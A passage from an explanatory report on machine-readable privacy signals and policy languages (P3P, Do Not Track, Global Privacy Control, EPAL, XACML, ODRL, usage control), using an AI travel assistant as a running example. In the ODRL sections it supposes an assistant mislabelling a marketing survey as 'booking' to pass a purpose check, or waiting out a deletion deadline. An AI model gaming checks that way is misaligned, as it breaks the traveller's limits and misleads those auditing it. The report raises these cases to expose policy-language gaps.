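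Across both groups, 19 sites had enough information for a comparison. The researchers found major discrepancies at 15 of them and slight ones at the other four. They had picked these sites because something already looked wrong, so the result cannot be applied to all 33,139 sites. It does suggest, as the researchers also say, that the 34 percent error rate is a minimum.

Full policies were also unreliable. Leon and colleagues report that, besides the conflicts with the written notices at all 21 popular sites, Cranor's team had found syntax errors in 73 percent of 14,720 full policies. Cookie blocking cannot directly explain these errors, because Internet Explorer ignored full policies when filtering cookies. Some errors in compact policies were presumably honest mistakes too.

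Compact policies could also be hard to maintain. According to the minutes of a W3C workshop (2002), a participant reported that the investment company Fidelity had found its compact policy harder to update than its full one. Cranor explained that a company kept its full policy in one place but had to change the compact version on each server.

The wrong people often wrote the policies. In Carson's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, described how this usually happened. A cookie stopped working, and a webmaster treated this as a technical fault and fixed it by adding a line of code. The webmaster did not realise that the line described the company's privacy practices. Polonetsky thought the legal department should have written it.

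### Whether a false policy was illegal

As early as October 2001, the legal publisher BNA reported that David Medine, a former FTC attorney, was worried about technicians writing P3P code without consulting lawyers. Medine saw a good chance that the FTC could use the law against unfair or deceptive practices to act against a company that misrepresented its practices in P3P.

A disclaimer might not have helped. When Wright began promoting his "DSA" token, Cranor (2001) replied that a site using it was still making a statement about its privacy practices, and that many people thought the FTC would probably consider it deceptive. The regulators at the 2002 workshop similarly called P3P policies in general "a representation to consumers on which they can be expected to rely".

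Proving what a site had declared would still have been hard, because a company could change the file on its server and deny that the old version had ever existed. W3C's *XML signed policy specification* (2003), a proposal that followed the workshop, suggested digital signatures so that a company could not later deny having issued a policy.

Rigo Wenning, the W3C lawyer who blamed browser makers for P3P's failure, maintained that the format was "perfectly legally enforceable". Wenning (2012) said this was why it had become so complex, since companies needed to be able to make correct statements. But Cranor found no public enforcement action based on P3P by June 2012, ten years after the standard came out and nearly two years after her team published a list of well-known sites with faulty policies.

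In March 2011, private plaintiffs filed a proposed class action accusing Amazon of getting around Internet Explorer's privacy settings. They called Amazon's compact policy "gibberish" in their complaint, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Settles Privacy Case*, and also accused the company of tracking users with Flash cookies, which a browser's ordinary cookie controls did not cover. IAPP's *Judge dismisses suit questioning harm* (2011) reports that Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the case that December because the plaintiffs had not shown any plausible harm. He added that they seemed to have accepted the site's cookies by shopping there.

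The plaintiffs got a little further with a revised complaint. Winston & Strawn's *Washington court dismisses two claims against Amazon in cookie dispute* reports that the court dismissed their claims for computer fraud and trespass but let those under state consumer protection law continue "in an abundance of caution". The computer fraud claim required losses of more than $5,000, and the court doubted that anyone could put a dollar figure on the harm.

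The plaintiffs then asked for all of Amazon's documents about its compact policy, but Lasnik ruled in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Protective Order* that the company did not have to produce them. The two sides settled on undisclosed terms, and the judge closed the case on 15 November 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *Amazon settles flash cookie lawsuit*. The settlement left open whether sending "AMZN" to a browser was deceptive.

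Plaintiffs also sued Facebook in February 2012 and Google in March, again over compact policies that were not real policies. The Carnegie Mellon study became an exhibit in the Facebook case, *In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation*.

### Whether a stricter browser would have fixed it

Leon and colleagues thought there would have been substantially fewer errors if Internet Explorer had checked for them. Polonetsky agreed that people would have worked harder on their policies if mistakes had led browsers to block their cookies, though he wanted browsers to avoid breaking too many websites.

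Microsoft later built a limited version of this check. Internet Explorer 10 and 11 had an "Enable Strict P3P Validation" option, which rejected any compact policy that contained an undefined token. Microsoft demonstrated it on a page with six third-party cookies. By default, the browser blocked the two cookies that had no policy and accepted the other four, two with valid policies and two with nonsense policies. With the option on, it also blocked the two with nonsense policies. But users had to find the option among the advanced settings, and most people never change their defaults, so it probably put little pressure on websites.

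If Microsoft had switched the option on for everyone in 2010, Internet Explorer would have caught only about a third of the faulty policies in the study, the 3,839 that contained invalid tokens. It would have rejected "AMZN" but accepted Facebook's "DSP LAW" and Microsoft's own "CAO PSA OUR", because they consist entirely of valid tokens.

A check for missing and conflicting tokens would have stopped those too, but not the string from the O'Reilly blog, so a webmaster whose old workaround failed could have pasted in that string instead. Leon and colleagues recognised that strict checks might lead to errors that are harder to detect. Amazon later replaced "AMZN" with a compact policy that appeared valid, and Cranor could not say whether it matched what the company did with its cookies.

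Strict parsing would not have helped companies that wanted to describe their practices accurately either. A company might build profiles only from anonymous data while also holding its customers' names. A compact policy doesn't separate the two, so the company would appear to be profiling people by name. Cranor thought that an accurate compact policy for Facebook would probably have led Internet Explorer to block its cookies, partly for this reason and partly because Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking. With a strict parser, Facebook would have had to change its practices, give up those cookies or send a false policy in valid syntax.

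If Internet Explorer had accepted only complete P3P policies, false ones would have been easier to prosecute. A company would have had to declare particular uses, recipients and retention periods, which an investigator could have compared with its records. A company that sends "This is not a P3P policy" can argue that it has promised nothing. Without such investigations, however, a stricter browser would mostly have led companies to send complete but false policies.

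## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

P3P relied on websites to describe their own practices. With the two signals that followed, Do Not Track (DNT) and Global Privacy Control (GPC), the browser instead sends the user's preference to the site as a single character. DNT dates from 2009. Every major browser adopted it, but no law required sites to respect it and few did. GPC dates from 2020 and conveys a similar preference, but in California and several other US states, a business that ignores it can be breaking the law. Comparing the two is close to a test of what legal force adds to a machine-readable policy, although the law was not the only difference.

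### How Do Not Track worked

A browser with DNT switched on adds "DNT: 1" to its requests. A value of 0 means the user is willing to be tracked, and a missing header means the user has expressed no preference. The final text of W3C's standard, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about someone's activity across several contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A context is a group of pages or services under the same control. A travel site could therefore remember which flights a visitor viewed, but an advertising network with a banner on that site could not add this to a record of what the visitor read elsewhere.

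Sites could also reply by publishing a status file at a fixed address or sending a response header with a code such as N for not tracking, T for tracking or D for disregarding the signal. If a user agreed to let a particular site track them, the browser would store that exception and send the site a 0 from then on. The replies had the same weakness as P3P policies, since a site could send an N and track people anyway, though the status file had an optional field for a link to an outside audit.

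The standard did not define what a site had to do when it received a 1, but a site could name a set of rules it claimed to follow. The working group wrote one such set, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019). Under these rules, the site that a person meant to visit could still collect data for its own use, including to personalise advertising, but could not pass the data to outsiders. Third parties could collect data only with consent, if they had permanently removed anything that could identify a person, or for one of four permitted uses: limiting how often someone sees an advertisement, billing and auditing, security, and debugging.

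### Why the working group failed

The group included people from Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Adobe as well as academics and consumer advocates. They were in effect deciding how much of the online advertising business a browser setting should switch off. This was hard because even a seemingly harmless permitted use, such as limiting how often someone sees an advertisement across many sites, generally requires a network to recognise the same person on each of them. Exceptions like this made the signal easier for advertisers to honour but less useful to the people sending it. Nothing forced the two sides to compromise, because a company that disliked the result could ignore the signal.

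The first dispute over Do Not Track (DNT) was about default settings, according to PPC Land, a news site that covers online advertising. Microsoft turned DNT on in the express setup for Internet Explorer 10 and Windows 8. On 7 September 2012, Roy Fielding, who co-edited the standard, committed a change to Apache, a widely used web server, that made it ignore DNT from every Internet Explorer 10 user. The change was active for only a month. Microsoft abandoned the default on 3 April 2015.

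The case for Microsoft's default is that it covered the many people who never change their settings. W3C sided with Fielding. Its standard required a deliberate choice by the user, and using a general-purpose browser did not count as one. W3C reasoned that recipients would respect the signal only if they believed the user had chosen it. That was probably right for a voluntary signal. Advertisers might give up tracking a few determined people but not everyone with a new Windows computer, so DNT had a chance of working only while few people used it.

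In January 2019 W3C published both Do Not Track documents as notes, citing too little adoption and no sign that more was coming. Apple removed the DNT setting from Safari that March, arguing that an unusual DNT value made a browser easier to recognise and so to track. Mozilla later removed it from Firefox. California's law on such signals required sites only to disclose how they responded, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored DNT.

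### How Global Privacy Control became binding

A browser with GPC switched on sends "Sec-GPC: 1" and reports the same setting to any script on the page that checks for it. The header has no 0 value, and according to PPC Land, the June 2026 draft of the standard requires servers to treat any value other than 1 as though the header were missing. This leaves browser developers and websites no room for improvised codes like those that filled P3P's compact policies.

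The signal is a request not to sell the user's data or share it for advertising elsewhere. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines a sale as a transfer "for monetary or other valuable consideration" (quoted in Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*), so a company can sell data without receiving money. Under the same law, sharing means a transfer for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses' sites, whether or not anyone pays. A site may still pass data to a service provider, a company whose contract forbids it to sell the data or use it for its own business. The law covers companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue, those that handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling such data.

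California created the right to opt out in 2018, and GPC's designers proposed the signal two years later as a way to exercise it. They did not have to get advertisers to agree on what tracking meant. Defaults also became less of a problem. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), a draft of the standard, allows tools to send the signal by default, for instance when most of their users would expect it. A Californian business cannot reject the signal merely because it doubts that the user chose it. Under the state's regulations, the business "shall treat the opt-out preference signal as a valid request", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), slides from a public session that August.

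The requirement to honour GPC took effect in January 2021. Since 1 January 2026, businesses have also had to show visitors that they processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". The agency's slides list five enforcement actions that involved GPC:

| Company | Date | Amount | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Attorney General |
| Healthline Media | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Attorney General |
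| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Privacy Protection Agency |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Attorney General |
| PlayOn Sports | Early 2026 | $1.1 million | Privacy Protection Agency |

These amounts also cover violations other than ignoring GPC. In the Healthline case, investigators opted out through the site's banner, its opt-out link and GPC, and the site still set 118 advertising cookies. Regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation in September 2025. P3P had produced no public enforcement in its first ten years, so this enforcement is a real change, but with five cases in four years, most companies still have little chance of being caught.

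Few people currently send the signal. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo support it, but the far more popular Chrome, Safari and Edge have no built-in setting. The California Opt Me Out Act, signed on 8 October 2025, requires browser developers to offer one from 1 January 2027. In January 2026 a developer proposed adding GPC to Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and Edge (Czarnecki, 2026, *Intent to Prototype*). Demand could be high. In a survey for *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94 percent of participants said they would turn the signal on, and 81 percent understood what it does. People often choose less privacy than they say they want, but they would have to change this setting only once.

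### Other states and Europe

Several compliance trackers counted twelve states that required businesses to honour opt-out signals at the start of 2026, including Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey, Oregon and Texas. Others counted eleven or eight, because the trackers disagreed about how to count laws whose rules were unfinished. Colorado keeps an official list of approved signals, and GPC is the only one on it.

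Europe has no equivalent duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, which would make machine-readable preference signals enforceable. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the article from its position on 18 June 2026. The European Parliament could still try to restore it.

GPC would also fit awkwardly with European law. A May 2026 study by Sebastian Zimmeck, one of GPC's designers, and five co-authors found that the signal could reduce consent banners but not eliminate them. According to PPC Land's summary, the GDPR has no settled definition of selling or sharing, and a separate EU law requires consent to store anything on a person's device, even if nobody sells the data.

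### How often sites honour the signal

Researchers can test a website's response to GPC by visiting it with the signal off and then on. Hausladen, Zimmeck and colleagues tested 11,708 sites this way from a California IP address. They looked mainly at the codes that sites use to pass a visitor's choice to advertisers. The simplest, the US Privacy String, has four characters, and a site that opts a visitor out should change the third from N to Y.

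About a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data used at least one of the codes the researchers looked for. In December 2023, 44 percent of those sites opted the visitor out in every code they used, compared with 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent that April. An earlier study found that only 12 percent of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. The two studies chose their sites differently, so some of the increase may not be real.

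Progress since then has been uneven. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular sites from California in late 2025. Nearly four in five had neither a US Privacy String nor its newer replacement, the Global Privacy Platform (GPP) string. With GPC on, 610 of the 1,310 sites with a US Privacy String (46.6 percent) set it to opt-out. Of the 1,092 sites with a GPP string, 47.2 percent set it to opt-out, compared with 15 percent in Hausladen and colleagues' crawl of April 2024.

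A correct consent string does not necessarily change what a page loads. Aziz and Wilson tried three ways of opting out: GPC, the site's own consent software, and strings they inserted themselves. Depending on the method, 54 to 60 percent of sites with a consent string loaded content from fewer advertisers than before. Only 5 to 7 percent stopped loading tracking pixels, the tiny images that notify another company of a visit.

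The privacy company webXray, whose founder used to work on cookie compliance at Google, counted advertising cookies instead. In March 2026 it scanned 7,634 popular sites twice, with and without GPC, and found that 55 percent set such cookies despite the signal. It reported failure rates of 86 percent for Google, 69 percent for Meta and 50 percent for Microsoft. PPC Land explains that each rate is the number of cookies set with the signal on as a percentage of the number set with it off. GPC therefore reduced Google's advertising cookies by 14 percent.

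All three companies disputed the audit. Google told CalMatters (2026) that the audit rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work", Microsoft said that some of its cookies were necessary for operations, and Meta called the audit a marketing ploy. webXray sells privacy analysis, but anyone with a browser can repeat its test on a given site. A more serious problem is that a cookie may not prove a violation. According to Google's documentation, its advertising systems switch to non-personalised ads when they receive a GPC signal in the states concerned. If they do, Google could set a cookie without using it for the advertising that the visitor had refused.

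### What an outsider can see

An outsider can see the cookies a site sets, the companies the browser contacts and the consent strings in the requests, but not the contracts that make some of those companies service providers or what happens to the data on their servers. A site can also send data to an advertiser from its own server after the visit, which leaves no trace in the browser. Outsiders can't always tell which sites the law covers, either. Hausladen and colleagues estimated that only 47 to 62 percent of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had enough Californian visitors to be covered for that reason, although others might be covered because of their revenue.

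For these reasons, a crawl in which half the sites ignore GPC does not show that half of them broke the law. Sites that return the right string may still be selling data. Still, these tests are a big improvement on P3P. Researchers could compare a P3P policy only with the site's other statements, but with GPC they can change only the signal and see whether the site behaves differently. If it doesn't, a regulator has a reason to demand the contracts and server records.

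### What else differed

GPC has done better than DNT despite having less browser support. Scope explains little of the difference, because both signals let a site use its visitors' data itself and both make an exception for service providers.

Consent software is a more plausible explanation. When GPC appeared, many sites already used third-party software to record visitors' choices, and some of these products can opt a visitor out automatically when they detect the signal. In Aziz and Wilson's sample, 17.8 percent of sites used the most common one, OneTrust. Honouring GPC may therefore have taken less work than honouring DNT would have. But sites bought much of this software to comply with privacy laws, so its effect is partly due to those laws.

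GPC also had support from two major newspapers, which may have made it easier for other publishers to accept. None of these differences gave companies as clear a reason to respond as the prospect of a fine, so the law is probably the main cause of GPC's greater success. Even so, not much more than half of the sites measured comply so far.

### What a single bit can and cannot express

P3P asked companies to describe their practices in codes, whereas a GPC signal only has to show that the user is invoking the statute, which contains the detail. The signal also arrives with the first request for a page. At the California agency's August session, Christo Wilson, Aziz's co-author, pointed out that consent software often loads after advertisers' scripts have started running, when it may be too late to stop them.

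GPC is a single bit, but passing the choice from one company to another is more complicated, and the choice can get lost. The browser sends GPC directly only to the companies it contacts. For companies further along the advertising chain, sites have to translate it into strings such as GPP, whose California section alone has 13 fields. Aziz and Wilson found sites whose two strings contradicted each other. In their crawl without an opt-out, 82.7 percent of the advertisers contacted never received either string from any site.

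Wright, Esteves and Zhao (2024), in *Me want cookie! Towards automated and transparent data governance on the Web*, criticise both signals as all-or-nothing. They propose that browsers send detailed terms with each cookie, on matters such as purpose and retention, and expect this to need regulatory support. Their criticism is fair, since a person might accept advertising from a shop's partners but not the sale of health data. But regulators have had trouble enforcing even a single term, and they would have to define each added term and find a way to test compliance with it.

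A single bit can stand for quite detailed obligations. The DNT compliance rules required third parties to use data only for the permitted use for which they had collected it, and to delete or de-identify it once no such use remained. But the bit cannot vary those obligations from one person to the next. In the trip task, the 600-euro limit, the 24-hour deadline and the rule about the sub-agent are this traveller's own terms, which no legislature could write in advance.

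The assistant could send GPC with every request it makes. If the traveller lived in California and the travel site was large enough for the law to apply, the site would have to stop selling the traveller's data or sharing it with advertisers. It could still use the passport number for its own purposes and keep it long after the trip, because the signal does not include a deletion request. A traveller with a budget in euros may well live in Europe, where the site would have no specific duty to honour the signal. Like P3P, GPC would not restrict the assistant itself in either place.

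## Richer policy languages: EPAL, XACML and ODRL

A single bit cannot express a traveller's own limits on purpose, retention and sharing, but three richer languages come closer. IBM designed EPAL, the Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language, for privacy rules inside a company. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language from OASIS, is for deciding who may access what. ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, began as a way to manage rights in digital media, and organisations now also use it for data licences and contracts.

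### EPAL and rules inside a company

EPAL was meant for writing the instructions that a company's own software would follow to keep the promises in its public P3P policy. *Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language (EPAL 1.2)* (Ashley, Hada and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a shoe seller with thirty shops, a mail catalogue, a telephone line and a website. Customers complain about unwanted marketing, so the company's privacy officer writes one policy for all four channels. Ashley and colleagues expected policy writers to have a legal background and no programming experience, unlike the webmasters who pasted P3P's compact policies into their servers.

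An EPAL rule allows or denies an action by a category of users, on a category of data, for a purpose. It can also include conditions and obligations. A travel company could write this rule for passport numbers:

| Part of the rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Ruling | Allow |
| User category | Ticketing staff |
| Action | Read |
| Data category | Passport number |
| Purpose | Booking |
| Condition | The customer has accepted the privacy notice |
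| Obligation | Delete the number within 24 hours |

Unlike P3P, EPAL can express that deadline and lets each company define its own categories and purposes in a separate vocabulary file, so an author who needs a category for airlines can add one. However, as Ashley and colleagues acknowledge, another company can interpret the policy only if it knows the same vocabulary.

W3C's *Team Comment on the EPAL Submission* (2003) also raised this problem and added that EPAL did not define which data falls into which category. The company's databases would have to store a category with each item. A passport number in the middle of an email would probably have no category, so the rule above would not protect it.

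### Why XACML spread and EPAL did not

IBM submitted EPAL to W3C in November 2003, hoping it would become a standard, according to Computerworld's *IBM hopes W3C makes its EPAL standard* (2003). W3C replied that EPAL was out of scope for the group then working on P3P 1.1, and left it to future groups. When W3C closed that group in 2006, EPAL was still only a submission.

XACML addressed a more general problem. A large company's security policy comes from its legal, finance, personnel and computing departments, while staff configure each system, such as the mail server or the remote-access system, separately. OASIS wanted XACML to be one language for all these systems, so that a company could change its policy in one place and see which safeguards were in effect.

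An XACML rule permits or denies a request if its condition holds. A policy groups rules and specifies a combining algorithm, which turns their results into one decision. Under "deny-overrides", the policy denies the request if any rule denies it; under "permit-overrides", it permits the request if any rule permits it; and under "first-applicable", it uses the result of the first rule that covers the request. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017) lets the decision point return "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate", which distinguishes a request that no rule covers from one that a rule allows.

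Combining algorithms are useful when more than one party sets the rules. OASIS gives the example of a person who decides some aspects of how a company may disclose their data, while the company decides others. A policy that contains both sets of rules and uses deny-overrides would deny a disclosure if either party's rules deny it.

EPAL handles such cases badly because its software reads the rules in order and ignores everything after the first one that applies. Suppose a hotel chain lets its staff read passport numbers if they delete them within 24 hours, and its parent company lets them do so if they record each use. If someone joins the two lists with the hotel's rules first, the software applies the hotel's rule and ignores the duty to keep a record. *Conflict and Combination in Privacy Policy Languages* (Barth, Mitchell and Rosenstein, 2004) names four desirable properties of a privacy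 language, including consistency and the ability to combine policies. It finds that EPAL has only one of them, and that an extended version could have three.

In a position paper for W3C, Sun Microsystems (2006) cited this problem as an argument against further work on EPAL. Sun also argued that privacy and access rules often cover the same data, so writing them in different languages could lead to contradictions. XACML could already do nearly everything EPAL did. Its privacy profile, an add-on that OASIS standardized in 2005, recorded the purpose for which a company collected data and required later uses to be consistent with it.

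Sun was not neutral, since it backed XACML. Its position paper, by Anne Anderson, cited two of her own papers to show that EPAL offered only a subset of XACML's functions. But IBM was involved in XACML as well as EPAL, so EPAL had no strong backer of its own. The announcement reproduced in Cover Pages' *Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* lists IBM among the companies behind version 2.0. Anderson also told the XACML committee, in *IBM Zurich Enterprise Privacy Authorization Language*, that an early version of EPAL borrowed XACML's syntax for conditions.

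XACML and EPAL also served different people. When a company uses XACML to keep intruders and curious employees out of its files, it writes the policy, runs the decision and enforcement points, and suffers if they fail. EPAL's rules mainly protected customers, who could not see whether the company applied them. This probably made EPAL harder to sell, although none of these sources tested that explanation.

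Sun called XACML widely adopted, while Morel and Pardo say only that it has some recognition outside academia. OASIS published a draft of version 4.0 in September 2024. XACML remains a language for use within an organisation. Sun acknowledged that it was unsuitable for negotiation because it did not define how to find what two general policies have in common. A traveller and an airline could each write an XACML policy and still be unable to compute whether their terms were compatible.

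### The trip task as an ODRL policy

ODRL was designed to express terms between parties. W3C made version 2.2 a recommendation in February 2018, and ODRL has since become important in data spaces, which are shared systems that organisations use to exchange data under agreed rules. The specifications of two data space initiatives, the International Data Spaces Association and Gaia-X, rely on it.

An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Each permission or prohibition concerns an action on an asset, such as a file or a piece of data. Either can name the assigner, who sets the rule, and the assignee, who must follow it. A constraint limits when a rule applies, and a duty is an act that a permission requires in return. The policy below expresses the traveller's limits on purpose, retention and sharing. It omits the lines that define the prefixes. Terms that begin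 with "odrl" come from the standard, and the traveller or the assistant's maker would have to define those that begin with "ex".

```turtle
ex:trip a odrl:Agreement ;
  odrl:profile ex:travel-terms ;
  odrl:conflict odrl:prohibit ;

  odrl:permission [
    odrl:assigner ex:traveller ;
    odrl:assignee ex:assistant ;
    odrl:target ex:passport-number ;
    odrl:action odrl:use ;
    odrl:constraint [
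      odrl:leftOperand odrl:purpose ;
      odrl:operator odrl:eq ;
      odrl:rightOperand ex:booking ] ;
    odrl:duty [
      odrl:action odrl:delete ;
      odrl:target ex:passport-number ;
      odrl:constraint [
        odrl:leftOperand odrl:dateTime ;
        odrl:operator odrl:lteq ;
        odrl:rightOperand
          "2027-03-02T09:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ] ] ] ;

  odrl:prohibition [
    odrl:assigner ex:traveller ;
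    odrl:assignee ex:assistant ;
    odrl:target ex:all-data-except-dates ;
    odrl:action odrl:distribute ;
    odrl:constraint [
      odrl:leftOperand odrl:recipient ;
      odrl:operator odrl:eq ;
      odrl:rightOperand ex:sub-agent ] ] .
```

The permission lets the assistant use the passport number for booking, and the attached duty requires it to delete the number by a deadline. The deadline is based on the assistant first reading the number at nine o'clock on 1 March 2027, so software would have to fill in the deadline when the assistant first reads the number. The prohibition stops the assistant from giving the sub-agent anything except the dates.

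Software can decide some of this by comparing identifiers and times. The rest depends on people having agreed what the words mean.

| Part of the policy | What software can decide | What people must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose is booking | Whether the request has the label "booking" | Whether trying a second airline is part of the same booking |
| Delete by the deadline | Whether a recorded deletion came in time | Which copies count, such as notes and backups |
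| Nothing but dates to the sub-agent | Whether the recipient and the data have the listed identifiers | Whether "arriving Tuesday for the trade fair" is only a date |

The purpose constraint is the weakest part. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth model purpose in *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* as a function that assigns each action a value such as "education" or "marketing". The constraint holds if that value equals the one in the policy. The formula doesn't connect the value to what the program does with the data, so an assistant could label a marketing survey "booking" and satisfy a constraint that requires "booking". EPAL and XACML also compare purpose labels. EPAL can place "booking" under a broader purpose such as "travel", but somebody still has to label the request truthfully.

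A shared vocabulary would at least help the assistant and the airline interpret the label the same way. Wright and colleagues recommend the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a community specification with a large taxonomy of purposes. But its terms are general. "Service provision" would cover a booking and much else that an airline does with a passport number.

### Conflicts, deadlines and the missing semantics

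Suppose the assistant tries to send the passport number to a sub-agent that will book the flight. The permission covers this, because distributing data is a form of using it and the purpose is booking, but the prohibition forbids it. ODRL lets a policy's author choose which rule wins, and the policy above puts prohibitions first. Without that line, ODRL would have treated the conflict as an error by default. If the policy had put permissions first, the sub-agent would have received the number.

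Sending the dates raises the opposite problem, because no rule in the policy mentions it. Bonatti and colleagues point out that ODRL does not specify what happens to an action that is neither permitted nor prohibited. The sub-agent therefore gets the dates if the software allows such actions, and nothing if it refuses them. A careful policy author would add a permission for the dates. Bonatti and colleagues recommend that ODRL add a setting for the default.

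The deletion duty is a worse problem because ODRL's specification describes a duty as a precondition for using the permission. Taken literally, this requires the assistant to delete the passport number before using it. Bonatti and colleagues note that, under this reading, ODRL cannot express a rule to delete personal data within a month of collecting it. They suggest that the intended meaning may have been that the assignee must only agree to the duty beforehand, but the specification does not define any such agreement.

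Making the deletion a separate obligation instead of part of the permission does not fully solve this. Under Bonatti and colleagues' definitions, a sequence of events complies with a policy only once every obligation has been fulfilled, and an access checker should allow a request only if the sequence including that request complies. The checker would refuse the first use of the number because the deletion has not happened yet. Sun warned in 2006 that rules about future deletion need software that can reason about time, and that this was still a research problem. Ensuring that the assistant deletes the number is a matter for usage control.

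Even the deadline is ambiguous. It may mean that the deletion must happen by nine o'clock, or that the duty exists only until nine o'clock, so an assistant could escape it by waiting. Bonatti and colleagues found that the specification's definition supports the first reading, but some of its examples seem to follow the second.

ODRL is better suited to the traveller's rule about asking before paying, because it can make asking a precondition of payment. But it does not distinguish between a duty that someone must fulfil once and one they must fulfil every time. If the traveller approves a hotel deposit of 50 euros, one program might ask again before buying a flight for 500, while another might treat the first approval as enough.

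These problems persist because W3C defined ODRL's meaning in ordinary prose. ODRL lacks a formal semantics, which would define mathematically what complies with a policy, so two programs can both follow the specification yet reach different decisions. Wright and colleagues report that critics have mostly complained about the lack of guidance on enforcement. ODRL also has no way to state which actions a policy governs, or what to do when two parties' policies overlap, as the traveller's deletion rule and the airline's record-keeping rules might.

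The W3C community group for ODRL has published a draft semantics that covers access decisions and monitoring. Bonatti and colleagues proposed a more general semantics in June 2025. They represent events as a time-ordered sequence of states and define compliance over that sequence. Programs that control access, compare policies or audit logs can all use this definition, and they prove that a later audit will never overturn a correct access decision. The proposal does not yet cover terms that depend on history, such as counts or the traveller's limit on total spending.

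### Translating plain instructions into ODRL

Few travellers could write the policy above, so researchers have tried using language models to write such policies. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on twelve cases from the cultural sector. In one, a German theatre gives three subscribers access to its data on show times, only in Germany and only until 10 May 2025. Each model tried each case in three ways, making 108 runs: first with only ODRL's formal vocabulary, then with plainer guidance and examples, and finally with a list of 16 or 17 rules for correcting its own draft, which worked best.

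The researchers scored the output with nine criteria. A policy had to have identifiers, data types, a title and other descriptive details, the right parties, a target, an action and at least one rule. Each constraint had to have all three of its parts, and the model could not invent terms outside ODRL or its extension mechanism. The paper reports accuracy of "up to 91.95%", the result for a single case after self-correction. It calculates this as 217 points out of 336, which is actually 64.6 percent. The 336 may be a misprint for 236, which would give the reported figure.

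All nine criteria are about a policy's form, so a policy that wrongly limited the theatre's data to France could satisfy them all. In the trip policy, a model could write "gteq" (at or after) for the deadline instead of the "lteq" (at or before) the traveller needs. The policy would still be valid ODRL, but it would require the assistant to keep the passport number for at least 24 hours.

Zhong, Huang and Du (2025) scored the form and meaning of policies separately in *AgentODRL*. They wrote 70 cases and used a language model to expand them to 770, some of which contained several policies or clauses that referred to one another. A validator counted formal errors. To measure meaning, one language model listed the separate points in the original instruction, and two others judged how well the policy reflected each point.

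Zhong and colleagues compared Mustafa and colleagues' self-correction method with their own system, which splits up complicated instructions, checks the draft against a list of points and sends formal errors back for repair. The table shows the average scores out of 100 on all 770 cases, without the splitting step:

| Model | Self-correction: form | Self-correction: meaning | AgentODRL: form | AgentODRL: meaning |
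|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8 | 88.9 | 99.4 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.4 | 56.2 | 92.0 | 72.4 |

The smallest model often produced well-formed policies that misstated the instruction. Form was also an unreliable guide to meaning with the largest model, GPT-4.1. With self-correction, it scored higher for form on clauses that referred to one another than on simple cases (96.3 against 92.7), but much lower for meaning (79.0 against 96.0). A validator that checked only form would therefore have ranked the less faithful policies higher.

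The scores for meaning have their own weakness, because language models produced both the list of points and the judgements. If the first model left an exception off the list, the judging models probably didn't check for it. An average also hides which points went missing, and losing one prohibition can matter more than getting ten other details right. Newer models would presumably score higher than these.

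A better translator would still have only the traveller's words, so the label "ex:booking" would be as unclear about a second airline as the original instruction. The software could ask the traveller about the second airline before it finalizes the policy, which would be especially worthwhile if the assistant is drafting its own rules.

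## Usage control: limiting what happens after access

An access check takes place before the assistant reads the passport number. The traveller mostly worries about what happens later, when the assistant might copy the number into its notes, send it to a second airline or fail to delete it. ODRL has terms for such rules, but its specification leaves unclear how software should apply them. Usage control, a branch of security research, extends access control to what a recipient does with data after getting it. According to *On Obligations*, by Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, this is difficult because nobody can guarantee a promise about the future when granting access. The person who handed over the data may not even be able to observe whether the recipient keeps the promise.

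### Checks before and during use

Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, published in 2004, set out a general model known as UCON. They wanted one framework for ordinary access control and for digital rights management (DRM), the technology that limits what buyers can do with films or e-books. In traditional access control, a system decides once and the right then lasts until somebody revokes it. A UCON system can also decide again while the use is going on. It draws on three kinds of test:

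- **Authorizations** look at attributes of the data and of whoever wants to use it, such as a price or a remaining balance.
- **Obligations** are acts that somebody must perform before or during the use, such as accepting a licence.
- **Conditions** concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

In the trip task, the spending limit is an authorization and asking before paying is an obligation. A rule that the assistant may book only while the traveller is awake would be a condition.

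Park and Sandhu illustrate checks during use with the example of a service that has room for ten people at a time. When an eleventh arrives, the system lets them in and cuts off whoever started earliest. A similar check would stop the assistant's search of the mailbox if the traveller withdrew access partway through. If the system checked only at the start, the search would continue to the end despite the withdrawal.

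### The 600-euro limit across two bookings

UCON's other addition is that attributes can change as a result of use. Park and Sandhu give the example of a customer with prepaid credit, and the traveller's budget works the same way:

```
allowed(assistant, booking, pay) ⇒ credit(assistant) ≥ price(booking)

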